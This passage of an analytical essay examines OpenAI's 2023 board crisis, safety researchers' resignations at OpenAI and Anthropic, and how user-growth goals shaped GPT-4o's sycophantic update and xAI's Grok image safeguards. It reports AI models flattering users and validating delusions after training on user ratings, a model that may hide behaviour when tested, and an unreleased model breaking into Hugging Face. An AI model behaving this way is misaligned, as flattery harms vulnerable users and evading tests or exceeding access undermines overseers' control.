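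Microsoft made the staff's threat to quit believable. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and supplied the computing power for its models. Within days of Altman's dismissal, it offered jobs to him and Brockman, and staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. People who quit in protest usually lose their income, but these employees might only have had to change employers, while the company would have lost most of its staff.

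The directors could still have refused to bring Altman back. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Legally she had a point, since the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose, not to the survival of a business. But if the staff and technology had moved to Microsoft, letting OpenAI collapse would have been a poor way to slow development, because the same people would have kept building the same models at a company where the nonprofit had no authority.

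A day, or possibly two, after dismissing Altman, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed it, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had proposed it. The merger would have given the board a credible replacement for Altman, but it is hard to see why employees who were ready to resign would have accepted a rival as their new employer.

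WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgement, and better preparation might have changed the result. If the board had completed an inquiry, published examples and agreed on a successor with Microsoft beforehand, some employees would probably have hesitated to sign. Toner thought Murati's position was particularly important. According to 凤凰网科技, she testified that Murati was watching to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she herself was the wind.

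Altman's victory was also incomplete. He returned without a board seat and got one only in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director. But Toner and McCauley left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

### Growth or honesty

In an April 2026 investigation for *The New Yorker*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made the strongest case that growth was the underlying problem. Farrow said they interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They used Sutskever's memos and notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary, they argued that OpenAI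 systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew, and that Altman repeatedly neglected safety commitments he had championed in public.

The documents are valuable because Amodei and Sutskever wrote them while they worked at OpenAI, before anyone knew how the conflict would end. But both had fallen out with Altman and now run competing labs. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz themselves describing the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei left at the end of 2020, so his notes cannot show how ChatGPT's success or later targets affected decisions.

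The memo that led to the dismissal contains many complaints with no clear connection to growth. OpenAI's lawyer went through passages with Sutskever that accused Altman of telling Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and of retaliating against Murati for criticism. Another passage faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research.

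GPT-4 Turbo is the most plausible case of growth affecting a safety decision. OpenAI was turning its research into products quickly, and skipping a review saves time. OpenAI announced the model at its first developer conference on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman, and the fixed date gave the company a reason to avoid delays. This suggests a motive, but Murati's testimony concerns what Altman told her about the lawyers, not a deadline or target that the review would have endangered. The most direct complaints that growth was crowding out safety became public only in 2024. They include the one the safety researcher Jan Leike made when he resigned and those about computing power promised to his Superalignment team.

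Growth probably explains little about why the board dismissed Altman, but much more about why the dismissal failed. A small research nonprofit with no valuable shares and no partner investing billions could have replaced its leader far more easily. By 2023, OpenAI's expansion had given almost everyone with influence over the company a financial reason to want continuity. This could have happened without anyone intending it, since equity was a normal way to recruit researchers and Microsoft's money paid for computing power that donations had not covered.

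It is harder to say whether that expansion was a choice. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder. Campbell accepted that commercial products required huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Campbell and the lawyers disagreed about what OpenAI was for. If its mission requires it to build the most advanced AI itself, it needs capital on a scale that only investors can provide. A lab that aimed mainly to make AI safer could have stayed smaller and kept a board that could say no.

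OpenAI's need for money shaped its research well before ChatGPT. When OpenAI sought its first investment from Microsoft, Bill Gates was unimpressed by its game-playing AI and by a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. According to 中国企业家杂志's account of Hao's book, researchers decided to train a larger language model partly to win him over. After the $1 billion deal in 2019, some of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology in return for its investment than Altman had told them.

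### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI has since moved some authority over safety away from its chief executive. Altman left the company's safety committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. Fortune (2025) reports that under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may observe all meetings of the for-profit company's board without being a member. This should make it harder for executives to launch a product without the directors responsible for safety knowing.

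The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than intended under the agreement, and suspects that the nonprofit lacks the staff and access to do more. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

Staff are less likely to revolt against the committee than against the old board, because delaying a single model threatens their wealth far less than dismissing the chief executive did. They might even support a delay if the committee explained the danger. The directors never gave staff such an explanation for their decision in 2023. The pressure on the committee would be much greater if the model were essential to OpenAI's revenue or to a planned share sale. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, roughly ten times its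 valuation in the share sale that helped bring Altman back.

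## What former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic say

Few of the OpenAI employees who backed Altman in 2023 have publicly explained why, but many of the safety staff who left in the following years have said why they left. They can report things that directors and law firms rarely see, such as whether a research team got the chips it needed. Their statements usually mix what they saw with what they think caused it. For example, a researcher may know that the chips went to another team but only be guessing whether the cause was a launch, a rival or the chief executive.

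### Complaints about priorities

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which he was well placed to know. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a broader judgement about other people's decisions. He mentioned no target for users or revenue. According to Fortune (2024), he ended by telling colleagues that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. OpenAI folded his team into its other research. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but didn't concede that products had taken priority.

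John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment research after Leike left and resigned less than three months later. Unlike Leike, he wrote that he wasn't leaving for lack of support and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. Both men went to Anthropic, so loyalty to a new employer can't explain why they disagree. Their accounts may differ because Leike's public complaint got the researchers more chips, or because Schulman wanted to leave on good terms after almost nine years.

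Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He later accused it of "recklessly racing" to get there first. He also disclosed that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. He had only heard about the test from others, but Microsoft later admitted it, so second-hand testimony from inside a lab can be accurate. In August, he told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. Colleagues could check that number more easily than his explanation that people had been "individually giving up", and Schulman's statement suggests that the explanation didn't apply to everyone.

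In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo and 10 others from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024) describes the letter as accusing companies of putting profits before safety. Bennett and Hudgins, for the American broadcaster PBS, describe it as warning of undue risk and insufficient oversight. The signers wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, but most of the letter is about what employees should be free to disclose. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed. One signer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at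 his current or former employer. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important.

William Saunders, who helped write the letter, gave more detail when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have allowed him and hundreds of other engineers to steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This testimony is unusually useful because it is specific and many colleagues could have contradicted it. Saunders attributed the weaknesses to a preference for fast deployment over rigour. He may be right, but young companies often have poor security even when they are not under pressure to move fast.

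Two other former OpenAI employees put more emphasis on competition. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible can be in trouble if others cut corners to catch up. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team at the same time. Brundage wrote that labs have a reason to cut corners partly because none of them can verify how careful the others are being. His argument resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which unsafe behaviour arises even without growth targets.

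Brundage did not present his departure from OpenAI as a protest, although Meyer (2024) reported it under the headline *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. The company said it supported his decision.

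### Advertising and revenue

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) reports that she considered the advertising strategy fundamentally incompatible with safe AI. Her own essay in *The New York Times* was more measured. She wrote that advertising isn't unethical, that AI is expensive to run, and that the first ads would probably follow the company's rules. She worried about later ones. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and she thought a business paid to exploit this information would have growing reasons to override its own rules, as she believed Facebook had.

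Hitzig had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, so she knew the economics firsthand. She inferred her prediction about the ads from another company's history. Of all the people who have resigned, she comes closest to naming a growth target. She wrote that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day, but she attributed this to press reports, not to anything she had seen at work.

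OpenAI had published its advertising principles a month earlier, promising to keep ads separate from answers and to put users' trust ahead of revenue. It also said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but that doesn't address Hitzig's point, because a company can try to get more people to open an app each day without trying to keep them there longer.

### Working methods

David Robinson, who led the OpenAI safety team's work on transparency, left the company in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he was also the main drafter of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases.

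*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks it needs. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He gave the example of an unreleased OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

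He proposed running AI companies more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning. 爱范儿 reports that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. This is his own observation, and such people could have worked in parts of the company he didn't know. He also wanted new scientific work on alignment before anyone builds a much stronger model, because today's models may recognise a test and hide how they would otherwise behave.

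Robinson blames culture for the sprint. Сизов (2026), in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, reports that Robinson wants the debate to go beyond particular rules or laws and sees the same cultural problems across Silicon Valley. This explanation is hard to test because "culture" can cover a founder's targets, the habits of startup investors, and engineers' pride in shipping quickly. Robinson's evidence shows that launches set the pace of safety work, but it doesn't identify who decided how fast to launch.

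An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests, so the company could still slow down for safety reasons.

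Calvin French-Owen, a software entrepreneur who worked at OpenAI for about a year until June 2025, was much more positive. In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, he wrote that safety was "more of a thing" there than online critics suggested and that many people worked on it. He saw more attention to practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons than to theoretical ones such as AI seeking power. He thought OpenAI should publish more of its safety work. He built products and was not on a safety team, so he could see that people were working on safety but may not have known when safety staff were overruled.

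French-Owen's essay also supports part of Robinson's account. His team built and launched Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks, and he often worked until nearly midnight. The company grew from about 1,000 people to 3,000 during his year there. He was proud of the launch and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its speed to make OpenAI look careless. He also recalled how much people measured success by subscriptions to the Pro plan, but he gave no target for this growth measure and didn't suggest that it had weakened a safeguard.

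Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal with the US Department of Defense. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she thought OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Kalinowski objected that the decision was rushed, but she did not connect it to a revenue goal.

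### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety disagreements, so complaints from Anthropic's staff are a useful comparison. If both companies face the same pressures, Altman's personality is less likely to be the main cause.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and whose work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter he wrote that he and the organisation "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same difficulty throughout society. He also wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI. The letter contains very little evidence about any particular decision at Anthropic and no example of a shortened test or a dropped safeguard, although many headlines treated it as a warning about the company. Anthropic thanked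 him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and warned against self-improving AI. Сизов reports that his comments led to a wider debate, during which Dario Amodei presented a plan for more cautious development. Coxon objects to the goal of self-improving AI itself. If he is right that it is too dangerous to pursue, moving OpenAI's target date from 2028 to 2030 would help only if someone used the extra time to make it safe.

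In a letter, Shaya Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief that it had to stay ahead helped speed up the race. Anthropic usually defends its strategy by saying that a lab concerned about safety does more good at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and influence rivals. Both could be true, since a careful lab might set a good example while also pushing its rivals to move faster. But an employee of one company can't observe how its rivals would have behaved without it, so Zarkesh's argument depends less on inside knowledge than Leike's complaint about chips does.

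### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave and speak publicly are not a random sample of staff. Suppose that 20 of a lab's 100 safety employees think the lab rushes its tests. If half of those 20 leave in a year, along with a tenth of the other 80, then 10 of the 18 leavers will be critics. An outsider who listened only to leavers would think that more than half of the safety staff held this view, when only a fifth did. The difference would be greater if the critics who left were more likely than the other leavers to write essays.

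Long lists of departures have a similar weakness, because they can't show whether safety staff leave unusually often unless we also know how often other staff leave. Gizmodo compiled one in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was about to leave. It included Brundage, the mental-health safety researcher Andrea Vallone, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the disbanded Mission Alignment team and then become chief futurist. But short careers are common at OpenAI, where Robinson was among the longest-serving employees after only three and a half years.

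In The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explains the departures by saying that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety work. If so, some people may have left because they disagreed with him about how dangerous AI is, even if OpenAI kept its promises. Their departures would then be weaker evidence of broken rules, but their disagreement would be just as important.

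Other pressures keep critics quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and he eventually kept them. After *Vox* revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about them and was embarrassed, but *Vox* then published documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

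Some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also banned criticism of the company. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would not enforce these bans against people who raised safety concerns. These changes make former employees' silence a little more informative than it was before, but people may still be careful because they hope to sell shares, work in the industry again or keep their friends. A California law that took effect in 2026 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it offers less help to someone who wants to publish an essay.

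Current employees can also lose their jobs. 爱范儿 relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam, who had already left, replied that he did not think researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved. The dismissals reveal little about safety if the researchers had shared model designs, but if they had shared evidence of a danger, other staff have learned to keep such evidence to themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

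Financial interests can sway a former employee's account for or against the company. 爱范儿 reports that after Robinson's essay appeared, some online commenters demanded that people who quit an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how much stock they own and have sold. Others suspected that the essay was covert marketing for OpenAI's stock-market listing. Robinson's defenders replied that people without savings often can't afford to speak at all. Disclosure would help, but a large shareholding doesn't necessarily make criticism less believable. Someone who still owns shares loses money if the criticism harms the company, whereas someone who has joined a rival may gain.

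### Agreement between people with different interests

Similar accounts are more convincing when the people giving them had different reasons to speak and did not rely on each other. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Adler were among the 12 former OpenAI employees whose brief in Musk's lawsuit opposed the company's plan to remove the nonprofit's control. They may have reached their views separately, but they had discussed and campaigned on the same questions, so it would be a mistake to count them as three independent witnesses.

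Robinson and Heidy Khlaaf both say that AI companies often ignore established safety practices from other industries. Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT, and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. Robinson left five years later, after spending much of that time writing the safety documents that OpenAI used to defend its releases. French-Owen, who enjoyed the pace of launches, agrees with Robinson, who resigned over it, that they are very fast.

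The former employees agree much less on the cause. Adler, Brundage and Kokotajlo emphasise the race between labs, while Robinson points to culture and Sharma to a general difficulty in living by one's values. Only Hitzig blames a particular source of revenue. None of them describes seeing a manager weaken a safety test to reach a stated number of users, dollars or chips.

This is only moderate evidence against the idea that growth targets are the main problem. In a company that works as Rasmussen described, a founder's usage goal might reach a safety tester only as a launch date. The tester would then describe a rush, as Robinson did, without knowing whether a target, a rival or an investor caused it. The people who set the launch dates would know more, but few of them have resigned in protest.

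Current employees have also spoken up. About 1,337 employees of the major Western labs signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Clark. They include senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and many presumably own shares that could lose value if progress slowed. Their request makes most sense if they think no lab can safely slow down alone, which again suggests competitive pressure. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, has also warned of a real risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near future, according to 爱范儿.

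The employees who signed the statement were also self-selected, and the statement concerns the speed of the whole industry, not what happened before any particular launch. A lab could anonymously survey everyone on its safety teams about whether a test they thought necessary had ever been shortened to meet a launch date, and who had set that date. No lab appears to have published such a survey.

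## User-growth goals and chatbot safeguards at OpenAI and xAI

Few of the employees who publicly resigned mentioned a usage figure, but others have described such figures to journalists, mostly anonymously. Their accounts of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok come closest to linking a specific usage measure to a specific safety decision.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI's staff used to judge their work by how impressive a demonstration looked. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, came from consumer technology companies and wanted to know how people used the product. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this "was controversial at the time", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation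 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no target for this rate that spring.

That month, engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users. They made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. The best performer was a version called HH inside the company. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

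Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because its responses pushed too hard to keep a conversation going and praised people extravagantly. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and one researcher had identified the risk in 2021. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, an office messaging service, to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day.

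Users complained immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The post-mortem traces the problem to training. OpenAI rates a model's practice answers with several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For HH, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

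OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' preferences, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger ziyunli. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much at science or reasoning, but the approach raised daily active users. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the method although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

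An A/B test was a poor check on training that rewarded answers people liked, because the test also depended on whether people liked the answers. It could also hide harm to a small minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If a new version made their delusions worse and they came back more often as a result, the version's test results would improve.

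### Where the two accounts of the decision differ

OpenAI and the Times agree that test users' positive reaction outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI wrote that it launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that the launch was the wrong decision.

OpenAI and the Times's sources disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had felt the model was "slightly" off. The Times's sources describe a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but complained only about tone when it reported its results. However, OpenAI had a reason to play down the warning, since overruling a clear warning looks worse than overruling a vague one.

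They also emphasise different measures. Leaders may have released HH because people rated its answers highly, in which case they misjudged its quality, or because people came back more often, in which case they put growth ahead of their own testers' judgement. HH did well on both measures, so its release fits either explanation. OpenAI includes usage patterns among the results it examines in an A/B test, but doesn't say how much they influenced this decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* states that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. The Times article it summarises makes a weaker claim, reporting that "performance metrics won out over vibes" but quoting no decision-maker who gave growth as the reason.

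OpenAI also had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, although Anthropic had developed a test for the behaviour in 2022. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. So OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this kind of imbalance even without a growth target. OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block future launches, even when the A/B results looked good.

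HH was in full use for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harm that reporters later found. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. These cases have no comparison group, and some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, so the count doesn't show how many crises ChatGPT caused or worsened.

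OpenAI's decision to return to the March version, known as GG, probably mattered more than the release of HH. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding by going back further. The reported reason was therefore GG's abilities rather than its effect on usage.

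OpenAI had some evidence that frequent use was not always a good sign. In 2020, its researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide AI companions, and found users who seemed emotionally dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She later said that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since troubled people may use chatbots more, but it was a reason to be careful about treating frequent use as success.

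### A safer model and a goal of 5% more users

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less flattering and pushed back against delusional thinking. A team of Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that the changes to reduce sycophancy also reduced engagement. If OpenAI expected that, it accepted lower usage to make the product safer. It hadn't needed to do so in April, when it withdrew an unpopular update.

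In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

This growth target was hardly a stretch goal, since it required growth of roughly 2% a month. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown by an average of about 7% a month, from 500 million in late April (according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) to 800 million by November. The Decoder reports that Altman told staff in early 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. The goal may have looked harder in October because, according to Platformer, usage had been flat since the summer. Even so, OpenAI knew several ways to increase usage, including making the chatbot more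 agreeable.

A modest target can still be harmful. Near misses led to the most cheating in the word-puzzle experiment, and a team trying to grow by 5% is more likely to miss narrowly than one trying to grow tenfold. But at OpenAI, the sense of emergency probably affected priorities more than the growth target did. The company uses yellow, orange and red to show how urgently a product needs to improve, according to Quartz. Turley justified the orange alert by pointing to rivals, and Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Given that growth, OpenAI might well have declared the same alert without a growth target.

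It is also hard to identify a safeguard that OpenAI weakened to reach the 5%. In mid-October, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers would be able to choose its personality, and adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it, though OpenAI later shelved the plan for erotic conversations. These changes could have helped OpenAI reach the goal, but users were asking for a warmer chatbot, and the published accounts don't establish whether Altman decided on the changes before or after the memo. That month, OpenAI also released an update that it said was better at recognising people in distress.

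### The "code red" memo

Altman raised the alert to red at the beginning of December, less than five weeks before the deadline for the 5% goal. His memo asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", meaning the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. The memo also called for OpenAI to lead rankings such as LM Arena, as Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. LM Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so aiming for first place similarly rewards pleasing answers.

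The timing of the code red fits pressure from the year-end goal, but competition from Gemini 3 explains it at least as well. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared a code red several times before when it wanted staff to focus on one thing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* notes that some employees had reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model, which is not necessarily a safety objection. In the system card, which reports its safety tests, OpenAI said the model responded better to prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health. The memo therefore shows that OpenAI returned to a risky training method under pressure, but not that the method made GPT-5.2 less safe.

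### "User active seconds" at xAI

After leaving his government post in May 2025, Elon Musk was constantly at xAI, sometimes sleeping at the office. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that he pressed to make Grok more popular. Two people told the reporters that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. At the time, Grok was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps.

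xAI relaxed its approach to sexual material in the same period. It had originally told staff who labelled training data to skip such material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer that rule had changed. One worker said that supervisors now allowed the labelling of AI-made nude images, and estimated that Grok's image generator complied with about 90% of the requests this worker saw to "undress" someone.

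Within weeks of Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion. The Post obtained Ani's instructions, which told it to be possessive, jealous and sexually suggestive. Another companion's instructions called for a connection that left users "breathless and wanting more right now". xAI clearly wrote these instructions to hold people's attention, which would raise a measure of time spent using the product.

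However, xAI's move towards sexual content may have started before the new metric did, so the metric may not have caused it. xAI sent staff a waiver about working with sexual and disturbing material weeks before Musk officially left government. The Post reports that he campaigned for the metric after he left, although it also describes him as a visible presence at xAI from early spring.

### The warnings and the wave of images

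Safety teams at X, the social network owned by the same company as xAI, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. X's filters usually caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which doesn't work for new AI-generated images. xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens.

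In December, xAI built its image-editing tool into X, so anyone with an account could use it. Late that month, users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to put the person in a bikini. Musk reposted such pictures of himself and Bill Gates. Shortly before the images spread, he had met staff and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator, according to a source quoted in CNN's report *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Around the same time as the meeting, three senior people who worked on safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

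The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images of people showed them in minimal clothing and that 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% includes people who appeared to be 18 and isn't limited to sexualised images, so it can't confirm the estimate of 23,000.

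Later accounts make the larger estimate sound more certain than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the Center's figure was an estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children. Dodds, in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, puts the number at 25,000 and describes the Center as a longtime critic of Musk. Even a tenth of the estimate would be more than 2,000 images in 11 days.

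### How xAI responded

On 1 January, an xAI employee wrote that the team was looking into tightening the safeguards. Two days later, Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. X called the images "isolated cases" and said it had fixed a failure in its safeguards, but Grok kept producing them, according to Knobloch's *Media report*.

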